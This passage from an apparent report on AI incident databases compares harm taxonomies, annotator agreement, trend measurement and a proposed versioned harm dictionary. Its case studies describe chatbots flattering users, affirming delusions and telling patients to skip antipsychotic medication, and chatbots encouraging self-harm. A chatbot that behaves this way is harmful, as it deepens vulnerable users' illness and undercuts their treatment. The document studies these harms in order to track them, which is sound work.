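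Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) is a more technical scheme for classifying causes than the MIT repository's causal taxonomy. An annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically, and marks each answer as "known" or "potential". The annotator also saves the relevant passages from the reports and explains the choice, so that a later reviewer can upgrade or downgrade the label. The MIT taxonomy is much simpler. It covers whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment.

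The next table applies all five schemes to the Dutch scandal. The CSET codes follow Hoffmann and Frase's description, and the rest are illustrative.

| Scheme | Possible codes for the Dutch scandal |
|---|---|
| CSET | Financial loss (tangible); differential treatment (intangible) |
| AIAAIC | *Financial and Business*; *Human Rights and Civil Liberties*; perhaps *Psychological* and *Political and Economic* |
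| MIT domain | Discrimination |
| GMF | Goal: fraud detection; technology: unclear; failure: potential bias in the data |
| MIT causal | AI or human; unintentional; after deployment |

The causes are harder to code than the harms. If officials chose nationality as a risk factor, an annotator could reasonably hold a human responsible instead of the AI system. The annotator might also decide that nothing failed technically, in which case GMF would not apply. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since the AIID also includes deepfakes and other incidents in which the technology worked as its users intended.

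### Maintenance and coverage

| Scheme | Maintainer | Versions and changes | Incidents coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | CSET | Two editions; readers can report coding errors, and organisations can adapt the framework | 100 with the first edition; 214 of more than 750 AIID incidents with the second, by 2024 |
| AIAAIC | A volunteer working group | First version in 2024; the group invites feedback and plans regular updates | 39 in early tests, from a repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues |
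| MIT domain and causal | MIT AI Risk Repository | The domain taxonomy had 23 subdomains in 2025 and 24 in 2026 | The full AIID dataset in April 2025, by language model |
| GMF | Its creators, Pittaras and McGregor | Public discussion of problems on GitHub, a site for software projects | 188 of more than 750 AIID incidents by 2024 |

By 2024, annotators had coded fewer than three in ten of the AIID's incidents with the second edition of CSET's taxonomy and about a quarter with GMF. Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any taxonomy across the full database. Mylius reports that a language model processed the whole dataset in 2025, so Sidhu and colleagues may mean only coding by people.

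Different groups are responsible for different schemes. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, the database hosts only schemes of sufficient quality and completeness, but the people who contributed a scheme remain responsible for it. The list still describes 23 MIT subdomains, although Sidhu and colleagues count 24. Incidents coded before the extra subdomain was added cannot have the new code unless somebody reviews them again. New MedDRA terms cause the same problem, but the MSSO at least publishes what has changed.

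Abercrombie and colleagues report that their scheme had taken more than 25 volunteers hundreds of hours, and they doubt that such effort is sustainable in the long term. They expect to add new specific harms more often than new broad types, much as MedDRA grows mainly at its lower levels.

A scheme that classifies incidents by technology may need more drastic revision. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Categories of harm should last longer, because people can lose money or suffer discrimination whatever the technology.

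### How consistently people classify incidents

CSET's process looks rigorous. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, a page of coding definitions, two annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review their work, and a random selection gets a further check before publication. Some of the rules resemble MedDRA's rule against inference. For example, annotators may record discrimination only on clear evidence, not because they would expect it from such a system. Other rules are crude. The count of people injured does not distinguish a scraped elbow from a lost limb.

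Paeth and colleagues, who include one of the framework's creators, report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it. They attribute the rest partly to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. They give no figure for the disagreement, so CSET's annotators can't be compared with MedDRA coders. Judging by the page title, the database appears to store each annotator's codes separately. If so, an outside researcher could calculate the agreement fairly easily.

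Annotators disagreed more about intangible harms. Hoffmann and Frase describe an AI camera at a Scottish football match that repeatedly mistook a bald official's head for the ball and failed to show the play. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, while others would say the fans or the official suffered emotional distress. CSET eventually stopped distinguishing actual from potential intangible harm in the AIID because the difference was unclear and the news reports seldom had enough detail.

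The AIAAIC group measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a score on which 1 means perfect agreement. Between February and April 2024, its members made more than 1,000 annotations of the 39 test incidents, compared their answers and rewrote definitions that caused disagreement. Abercrombie and colleagues expect the score to rise as the definitions improve, but never to reach 1. Everyone who took part in the tests had helped to develop the scheme, so newcomers might well agree less often.

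Mylius's system, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, replaces the annotators with a language model. The April 2025 version prompts Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to summarise each incident, identify the harms and assign the MIT categories. It then prompts the model separately to rate the severity of each harm on a scale with ten categories, based on CSET's. The second prompt leaves out commentary from the news reports, because Mylius found that this commentary contributed to mistakes. The model also writes a short reason for each decision, which helps people find errors.

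Spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and by much more in a few. Mylius calls this estimate preliminary and advises readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative. The estimate covers only severity, so it doesn't measure how often the model chose the right type of harm or cause.

Newer models may do better, but because the system used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, a model update could change its codes even if the taxonomy stayed the same. An analyst would need to know the versions of both the model and the taxonomy to interpret a change in the results.

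### When annotators disagree about what to classify

People can disagree about what counts as one incident before they choose a category for it. In drug safety, a valid case report concerns one identifiable patient. The AIID has a single entry for the Dutch scandal, which harmed thousands of families. Making an entry for each family would have required information that the public sources do not contain.

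The start and end of the incident are also unclear. Paeth and colleagues note that nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and that the harm to the families continued long after the accusations. CSET's rules tell annotators to enter the earliest date, estimating it if necessary, which at least makes their answers more consistent.

Repeated failures raise a similar question. If a translation program makes the same sexist error for a million users, a database could record one incident or a million. The AIID's editors have proposed calling such repetitions "variants" of a known incident if they have the same cause, involve the same system and produce similar harms. But news reports often lack the technical details needed to tell whether, for instance, two car crashes had the same cause.

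The AIID includes incidents with no identifiable victim, although Paeth and colleagues consider these the most difficult to analyse and compare. In one, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election result. It is difficult to say that any one viewer was harmed, but the effect on society could be serious.

### One scheme or several

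The AIID deliberately hosts several classification schemes because its founder, McGregor, assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The football camera incident supports his assumption. Sidhu and colleagues defend this arrangement by distinguishing definitions from taxonomies. They argue that conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because they determine who must report, so governments need to reconcile them. Taxonomies can coexist, in their view, because people use them to answer different questions, such as what harm occurred and why.

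In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the basic fields of the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository and found them incompatible. The AIID had no field for the name of the AI application or the sector it affected, while AIAAIC had none for the people harmed. Neither recorded severity or the software version. Agarwal and Nene propose that databases share 30 standard fields, including eight types of harm, so that analysts can combine records from different countries and industries.

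They also object to some of AIAAIC's entries, such as smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, which they say did not result from any AI application. They add that a lawsuit over the use of copyrighted works to train AI models may not fit the OECD's definition. But that definition explicitly includes the *development* of AI systems and breaches of intellectual property law, so the lawsuit could well fit if its claims are true. The turbines are arguable too, because the definition covers indirect harm to the environment.

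Using several schemes is much easier to justify when each records something different, as the device codes for malfunctions, injuries and causes do, than when two schemes classify the same thing differently. Suppose someone publishes a pornographic deepfake of a real person. An AIAAIC annotator could record psychological and reputational harm. CSET's edition for the AIID has neither category, so its annotators would probably record the deepfake as "detrimental content". A researcher who searched both sets of codes for psychological harm would find the case in only one.

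Hoffmann and Frase propose a compromise in which organisations start from a common base, adapt it to their needs and document every change so that others can map the results back to that base. Agarwal and Nene argue for uniformity, but their proposal combines the standard fields with a special taxonomy for sectors such as telecommunications and energy.

Mylius suggests another way to combine records: have a language model reclassify old incidents under whichever scheme the researcher needs. The original choice of scheme would then matter less, provided the databases keep the reports and the model classifies them reliably. But the model cannot supply facts missing from the reports. If a news article about the deepfake does not mention how it affected the victim, the model would have to leave out the psychological harm or guess.

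## Measuring trends in AI incidents

Even if a language model reclassified every old AI incident correctly, a rising count would not show that AI was becoming more dangerous. The number of incidents in a database is roughly the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of conversations with a chatbot or the miles that self-driving cars travel. Suppose people have three times as many conversations with a chatbot as last year, each conversation is half as likely to cause harm, and the share of harms reaching the database rises from 3% to 4%. The number of harms in the database doubles (3 × 0.5 × 4/3 = 2), although the chatbot has become safer to use.

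### Which incidents reach a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, one harm in 64 would reach the database.

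Sudden and dramatic events are the most likely to enter incident databases. A fatal crash of a self-driving car has a time, a place, a victim and usually an official investigation. The harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may have none of these. Each applicant sees only a refusal, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that databases built on media coverage over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world.

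The count also depends on who looks for incidents. The AIID relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles, and by 2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the database's incidents. The number of recorded incidents could therefore fall if one of them submitted fewer reports.

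The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) instead uses software to group news articles about the same event and a language model to sort the groups. By 2026 it held 9,218 incidents, compared with 1,460 in the AIID, but duplication accounts for part of the difference. The software compares articles within a moving four-day window, so coverage of a lawsuit months after a death can be recorded as a second incident.

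### A question that can be counted

Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to start with a precise question instead of a total. Their format for the question, SORT, has four parts. The right-hand column shows the question for their main case study.

| Part | Meaning | Case study |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
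| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. **Direct measurement** from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. **A combination of partial sources**, such as surveys and company statistics. Incident databases supply a minimum for the harm.
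3. **Expert judgement**, in which specialists give a plausible range.
4. **Abstention**, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. Dividing harm by exposure shows whether each use has become more or less harmful, which leads to one of four trajectories:

| Exposure | Harm per exposure | Trajectory | Suggested response |
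|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Rising | Falling | Mitigating | Keep watching in case the safeguards fail |
| Falling | Rising | Concentrating | Protect the people still exposed |
| Falling | Falling | Receding | Continue what works |

If the evidence cannot establish both directions, the question is unclassifiable. The labels describe direction, not size, so a harm labeled "mitigating" can still be very large and growing.

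Comparing two periods gives the correct trend even if a source misses nine harms in ten, as long as it misses the same share in both. It is doubtful that this share stays the same when a subject suddenly becomes news.

### Chatbots and self-harm

For the case study, Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025. A language model searched the AIID for matching entries and estimated how many cases each one represented. The researchers also searched AIM, then made their own estimates from company and survey data.

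| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Cases in those entries, according to the language model | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases left in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

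The jump in the second row comes almost entirely from two composite entries, which describe a pattern instead of a single event. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as self-harm. Of the other ten entries, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and one was a warning from the American Psychological Association.

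The two large entries count the wrong things. One counts users with suicidal thoughts, who are part of the opportunity for harm, since the chatbot may have answered them well. The other counts harmful characters, but the question is about conversations. The framework treats database counts as a firm minimum, but 10,014 is not a minimum for anything the question covers. Under the paper's written procedure, analysts also should not infer a trend from a database with fewer than three full matches in either period, and the AIID had only two for 2024.

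These errors did not affect the main result, because the estimates in millions came from other data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that rate to all US chatbot users, and estimated that the number of weekly users had grown from 34 million to 243 million over the two years. They used OpenAI's published tests to estimate that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

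The researchers classified the trajectory as mitigating because exposure tripled while harmful responses rose by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per conversation fell to roughly 0.56 of its earlier level. To allow for error, they let each harm estimate vary by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then repeated the classification on many random draws. Of these draws, 58.6% were mitigating, 31.6% were unclassifiable and 9.8% were escalating. These percentages depend on the researchers' rough choice of error factors.

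The weakest assumption is that every chatbot improved as much as OpenAI's. By the end of 2025, rivals had about 40% of users. If they had that share all year and did not improve, the harmful share for 2025 would be about 44% (0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 60%), still below 60%. The direction of the trend therefore looks reasonably robust, provided OpenAI graded its own models fairly. The totals are much less certain, because OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, where responses may be worse than usual.

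Yearly totals also don't show changes within 2025. In the researchers' figures, harmful responses rose with use until July, then fell by more than half in August. An average over all users could mask a worsening problem among teenagers on companion platforms, who feature in most of the prominent cases.

### What one entry stands for

A failure in a popular model can reach millions of people, so trends depend heavily on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem for harm spread over many people or over many separate deployments of one model. In the chatbot study, one AIID entry represented thousands of people, but only three individual cases remained from 77 AIM entries after the researchers removed duplicates and composites.

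The same thing happened when Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for investment scams that used deepfakes. The 21 matching entries for 2025 represented between 23 and 970,166 victims, a range too wide for any statistical adjustment to correct. The researchers labeled that question unclassifiable, along with wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.

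They did check the language model against human raters. In judging whether an entry matched the question, the model agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, though the sample was very small. The agreement scores do not cover the number of cases per entry, which is where the problem arose.

An analyst can avoid some of this by separately counting database entries, distinct failures, people harmed and occasions of use. A company fixing a fault mainly needs the number of distinct failures, while a health ministry needs the number of people harmed. Surveys and platform data will give better estimates of very common or private harms than any collection of incidents.

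### News reports against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check incident counts based on news reports, because California requires companies testing the cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to check the AIID.

Their method borrows from disease surveillance, where officials often have to act on incomplete counts. It assigns each type of incident to one of six phases:

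1. No evidenced occurrence
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated
4. Endemic and unmitigated, meaning persistently common
5. Endemic and mitigated
6. Rare and mitigated

The researchers designed a statistical pipeline that corrects for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, then assigns a phase based on the level of risk and its recent trend. Reports on self-driving cars, for example, appeared an average of 170 days after the incident.

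The AIID had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, and none in 57% of the months. From January 2019, when both sources had data, the correlation between its monthly counts and California's was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for a delay of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The study gives the shared period as 85 months, although its stated dates span 74. Correcting this would be unlikely to make the agreement strong.

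This shows that a monthly count of news reports cannot substitute for a count of collisions. It doesn't prove that the AIID misses serious crashes, because the state's figures include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the AIID's incidents by the miles driven. The raw count was flat and the rate per mile appeared to fall, which they interpret as growth in use rather than growing danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Mengesha and colleagues had better data. US crash reports for automated vehicles rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 reports per million miles, although the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated and one crash can generate several reports.

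Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics should inform a panel of experts, not replace it. To illustrate, they read the AIID's reports and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Their reasoning is sensible, but it is weak evidence that a panel would succeed. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that incidents mostly follow mileage. That assumption largely rules out a decline in safety, which is what a regulator would most want to detect.

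Their second case study had no official record to check against. They used 296 deepfake incidents and estimated exposure from the number of "stars" that users had given eight software projects on GitHub. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, and this result held under many changes to the settings. But starring a project is more like bookmarking it than using it, and stars don't count people who make deepfakes with a commercial app. Under the six-phase rules, the recent period was "endemic and mitigated". The researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had structurally lowered the risk.

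### Whether disproportionality would work

Drug safety analysts also lack exposure data, and they partly avoid the problem by comparing shares of reports. The same approach is attractive for AI because if journalists cover all of one company's failures twice as often as its rivals', reports of every type of harm double and the shares stay the same. The method needs many reports, a named product and version, stable terms and a suitable comparison group.

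The AIID has too few reports to answer most questions. Suppose 30 of its 1,460 incidents involve one chatbot, and 73 incidents (5%) involve a particular harm. If three of the chatbot's incidents involve that harm, the rate is 10%, twice the average. The reporting odds ratio is 2.2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 7.3, so the excess could easily be due to chance. Some drug studies set a much higher minimum than three reports. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) required over 100 for each drug, after removing duplicates. AIM is larger, but it contains duplicates, which would make weak evidence look strong.

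The AIID and the AIAAIC Repository also identify products poorly, because neither records the software version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the information in public databases as mostly high-level. The lack of version data is a serious gap for chatbots, because OpenAI's test results improved so much during 2025 that a single count for "ChatGPT" would combine very different products. The European Commission's draft form includes a field for the software version, but the EU is not obliged to publish the reports.

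Stable terms are easier to achieve, as long as the analyst uses the same version of the classification scheme and of the model that applies it throughout.

Choosing a comparison group is harder. Comparing a chatbot with everything else in the AIID would show an excess of bad advice simply because systems such as self-driving cars and facial recognition do not give advice. The comparison can be narrower, as in *Safety Profiles Related to Dosing Errors of Rapid-Acting Insulin Analogs*, which compared fast-acting insulins with other insulins. But comparing chatbots only with other chatbots leaves even fewer reports, and it cannot correct for journalists who look especially hard for one harm in one product, such as suicides linked to a famous chatbot.

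The FDA's reports on AI medical devices do better on product names and coding, but they are a poor basis for comparing products. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to AI devices cleared by the FDA. A system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 of them and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. If the first product were compared with the rest, misidentified bacteria would look strongly linked to it, mainly because the other devices do not identify bacteria. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the reports, and both reported deaths were apparently unrelated to the device.

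No published study appears to have calculated disproportionality for AI incidents. The closest proposal, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), instead tests whether one system harms some groups of people more than others. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone exposed to the system. It updates as each report arrives and adjusts for the number of groups examined.

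The researchers tried the test on mortgage decisions and on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Given the vaccine reports in the order they arrived in 2021, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the settings. That would have been between late February and late April. Because the researchers already knew which condition to look for, this shows how quickly the test can find the affected group, but not whether it would have discovered the problem.

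Such a test might have suited the Dutch benefits system, because the tax authority knew whom it had assessed. Suppose families with a second nationality made up 20% of those assessed but 35% of those who reported a wrongful accusation, or 1.75 times their expected share. Even if these families were up to 25% more likely than average to report a harm, their true risk would be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

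The calculation requires individual complaints about one system, so Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues of major events such as the AIID. It also depends on people's willingness to complain. If the families had been too frightened of the authority to complain, their share of the complaints would have been low and the test might never have raised an alarm.

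## Designing a versioned dictionary of AI harms

Incident reports can show a trend only if their categories keep the same meaning from year to year. Sidhu and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how categories can stay meaningful as AI changes without continual revisions that make old and new counts impossible to compare.

Drug safety offers a partial solution. MedDRA's revisions also disrupt trends, but users can often correct for this because case reports keep the reporter's original words, codes are permanent, releases are dated, and experts can revise a standard query without changing any report.

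All of this would work for AI reports too, but it doesn't settle which categories to start with. MedDRA's 27 top classes hardly change because most of them follow the body and its diseases, and the body's organs stay the same when new drugs arrive. AI systems have no comparable fixed structure on which to base categories.

Categories of harm to people are likely to be the most stable part of the dictionary, so comparisons over long periods should use them, and descriptions of the technology should go in a separate field. The dictionary also needs terms for how systems behave, which are harder to anticipate. Hardly anyone in 2015 would have thought to request a term for a chatbot that encourages a delusion, and revising the dictionary later cannot recover details that old reports left out.

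### An illustrative design

The design below is an illustration that no organisation has adopted or tested. The last column shows how a coder might describe one family's case in the Dutch benefits scandal.

| Field | What the coder records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What happened to a person, group or institution | *Benefits wrongly stopped* |
| System behaviour | What the AI system did or produced | *False flag for fraud* |
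| Cause | Why the system did it, once somebody has investigated | *Nationality as a risk factor* |
| Severity | How intense the harm was, and whether it meets a fixed list of serious outcomes | Severe; child in foster care |
| Certainty | How strong the evidence is for the harm, for the behaviour and for a link between them | Confirmed; confirmed; probable |

The reporter's words, the product, its exact version and the dates go into ordinary fields that need no dictionary. The dates still need definitions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template has a field for when an incident ended but doesn't explain what "ended" means. One company might enter the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

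Reporters often don't know the cause at first. The Commission asks for the likely cause in its template and leaves the root cause to the final report. The OECD asks from the outset whether the system caused the harm directly or contributed to it, and its framework offers categories such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error. The illustration follows the Commission's template and adds a code for "not yet investigated", because an early guess can stay in a database permanently.

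The harm and behaviour fields each have three levels. Entry terms, such as "payments cut off", are grouped under concepts, and concepts under broad classes such as financial harm. Entry terms and concepts work like MedDRA's lowest level terms and preferred terms. With 500 concepts, the AI Incident Database would have only about three incidents per concept, so a first version might have 100 concepts.

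The dictionary could use MedDRA's terms for illnesses and injuries, as the device codes mostly do. Every other concept would need a written definition, because people who code AI incidents don't share professional training the way doctors and nurses do.

Anyone, including a user's family, could request a change to the dictionary. A request would need a proposed definition and at least two real reports that the existing terms describe badly. A panel would publish its decision with reasons. The dictionary would have two releases a year. Either could add new concepts, but only one could change the broad classes.

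The dictionary would also have an emergency route for adding terms, which ICH had to improvise for COVID-19. In the illustration, the panel can issue a provisional term within two weeks if no existing term fits reports of a serious harm. The term gets its permanent code at once. At the next release, the panel must confirm, rename or retire it, and a retired term stays readable in old records.

### A family's report about a chatbot

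*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week in which she had a cold, did not sleep at all and behaved strangely. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. After confiscating her phone, her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

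Doctors admitted her and found no physical cause. Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of intensive treatment, including the antipsychotic olanzapine. About two months after the first hospital visit she became depressed, and doctors eventually diagnosed her with bipolar disorder.

Suppose her parents had reported this to a body that used version 1.0 of the illustrative dictionary, which has no term for a chatbot that supports a delusion. Version 1.1 then adds one.

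| Field | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | *Grandiose delusion*; *Auditory hallucination*; *Insomnia* | No change |
| System behaviour | *False information* | *False information*; *Affirmation of a delusional belief* |
| Cause | Not yet investigated | No change |
| Severity | Severe; hospital admission | No change |
| Certainty | Harm confirmed; behaviour confirmed; link possible | No change |

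The certainty field needs separate ratings for the symptoms, the chatbot's replies, and the link between them. Doctors observed the symptoms, and the chat log documents the replies. The link is much less certain because the girl had a family history of mood disorder and earlier symptoms of anxiety and depression. She was also under pressure at school, probably had a viral illness, and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her recovery doesn't settle the question, since she was taking an antipsychotic. She recalled talking to the chatbot for five hours at night, so even if it contributed, it may have done so partly by keeping her awake.

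Other published cases have similar gaps. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review by Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), found no case that established causation. The closest parallel to restarting a drug is in *You're Not Crazy*, by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), which describes a patient who relapsed after she went back to a chatbot, but who had also stopped taking her antipsychotic.

### Choosing the new term

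Many people call this "AI psychosis", so someone would probably request a harm term with that name. The panel should refuse it because the name combines an illness with an alleged cause, so a coder who chose it would be making a causality assessment without meaning to. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that Pierre prefers the more careful "AI-associated psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that even this term is a description and not an established diagnosis.

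*Affirmation of a delusional belief* avoids the problem because it describes only what the chatbot did, which a coder can check against the messages. Anyone looking for cases of "AI psychosis" could use a standard query. The narrow version would retrieve only reports coded with both a psychotic symptom and the new behaviour term, while the broad version would retrieve every report of a psychotic symptom in a chatbot user.

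Psychiatrists have proposed a different scheme, which gives the chatbot one of four roles: catalyst (it brings on new symptoms in a healthy person), amplifier (it worsens existing symptoms), coauthor (it develops a harmful story with the user) or object (the delusion is about the AI). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) applied the scheme to 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot was classed as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a coauthor in none, and one patient fitted no role. The raters agreed 83.3% of the time. Because most cases were classed as amplifier, raters choosing roles at random in the same proportions would agree about 47% of the time.

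All three roles could also apply to one patient, because "coauthor" describes the chatbot's behaviour, "catalyst" its effect, and "object" the content of the delusion. With a separate field for each, the coder would not have to choose between them.

Two more cases show how the fields work together. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports on the treatment of a 19-year-old man with psychosis who had named his chatbot "Noah". The chatbot endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip his medication. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. ChatGPT told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and discouraged him from taking olanzapine. Shah and Morrin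 had the transcript but considered the drugs the more likely cause and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

A query for chatbots that discourage treatment would retrieve both men but not the girl, while a query for grandiose delusions would retrieve the girl and the older man. A single label of "AI psychosis" would group all three and not show that one of them had taken four other substances.

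### What happens to the earlier records

When a new version of the dictionary adds a term, old reports get it only if staff reread them, as with MedDRA. Staff should add the new code beside the old one, with the date and dictionary version.

A keyword search isn't enough to identify these cases. Bergson and colleagues searched the notes of patients with psychotic disorders for words related to AI and discarded incidental matches, leaving 73 patients. Only 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for instance to find recipes. Two raters sorted the patients into these groups with 86.1% agreement, and a third person settled disagreements.

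Suppose a database receives 40 reports of psychotic symptoms in chatbot users in the year before version 1.1, and another 40 in the year after. When staff reread the older reports, they find that the chatbot affirmed a delusion in 20 of them. Another eight contain too little detail to tell.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| All reports of psychotic symptoms in chatbot users | 40 | 40 |
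| Reports with the new term, if nobody rereads the old ones | 0 | 25 |
| Reports with the new term, after rereading | 20 to 28 | 25 |

The behaviour seems to appear suddenly unless an analyst rereads the earlier reports. Rereading shows that there may have been no increase at all, but it cannot rule out a small rise or fall. The eight thin reports cannot be coded any better unless someone kept the conversations.

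### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

Doctors in different countries may use different names for a lung disease, but they seldom disagree about whether it is bad for the patient. People do disagree about what counts as bias or misinformation, so coders could record concrete events and apply contested definitions only in the queries run on those records. If a lender's model rejects more applicants from one district, for example, coders can record the rejections and the difference between districts. One query on these records might count every such difference as discrimination, while another might count only those that remain after adjusting for income.

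This works less well for misinformation. A coder can check a wrong polling date against an official source, but many political claims have no source that both sides accept. The dictionary would have to leave those out or record only that someone disputed them. Either choice would lose useful information, but coders who apply a category according to their politics couldn't produce a reliable trend.

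A drug safety report needs an identifiable patient, but some AI harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections or courts, have no particular victim. The dictionary could have a separate type of record for harms to a population, with a measure and a period, and analysts would keep these records out of the case counts. Most of the evidence would still have to come from surveys and studies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that adverse event reporting in general complements large-scale studies and randomised trials but can't replace them.

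Companies would also code many of their own incidents, as SmithKline Beecham did in Study 329. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives examples of companies in other industries that did not acknowledge problems when the rules were vague or had loopholes. When American rules on car defects were vague, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and in one case later recalled cars for the problem they had denied. Some state laws exempted encrypted data from breach reporting rules, so companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

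Definitions would therefore need to be precise, and outside coders should recode a random sample of company reports without seeing the original codes. The sample should also include complaints the company decided not to report. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. Most users' complaints, in their own words, would probably stay with the companies unless an auditor could ask for them.

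Most model updates wouldn't need a new term, so a dictionary with two releases a year could keep up with models that change every few weeks. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of their 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, and that a later OpenAI model challenges delusions more often in simulations. If chatbots improve, the term for affirming a delusion can stay the same while its count falls, and the version field shows which models improved.

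A more serious worry is that early standardisation could lock in the wrong categories. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of reportable harms and revising it periodically, because minor reports have overwhelmed some broad reporting systems. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues agree and cite California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.

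But Bommasani and colleagues also value adverse event reporting because it can reveal harms that regulators did not list in advance. A tightly defined list makes those harms harder to find. They propose combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. A dictionary could support this if the duty to report stayed narrow while the vocabulary covered anything a user might describe. The maintainer should also publish the share of reports that no term fits. If that share grows, the categories are probably out of date.

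### The reporting system behind it

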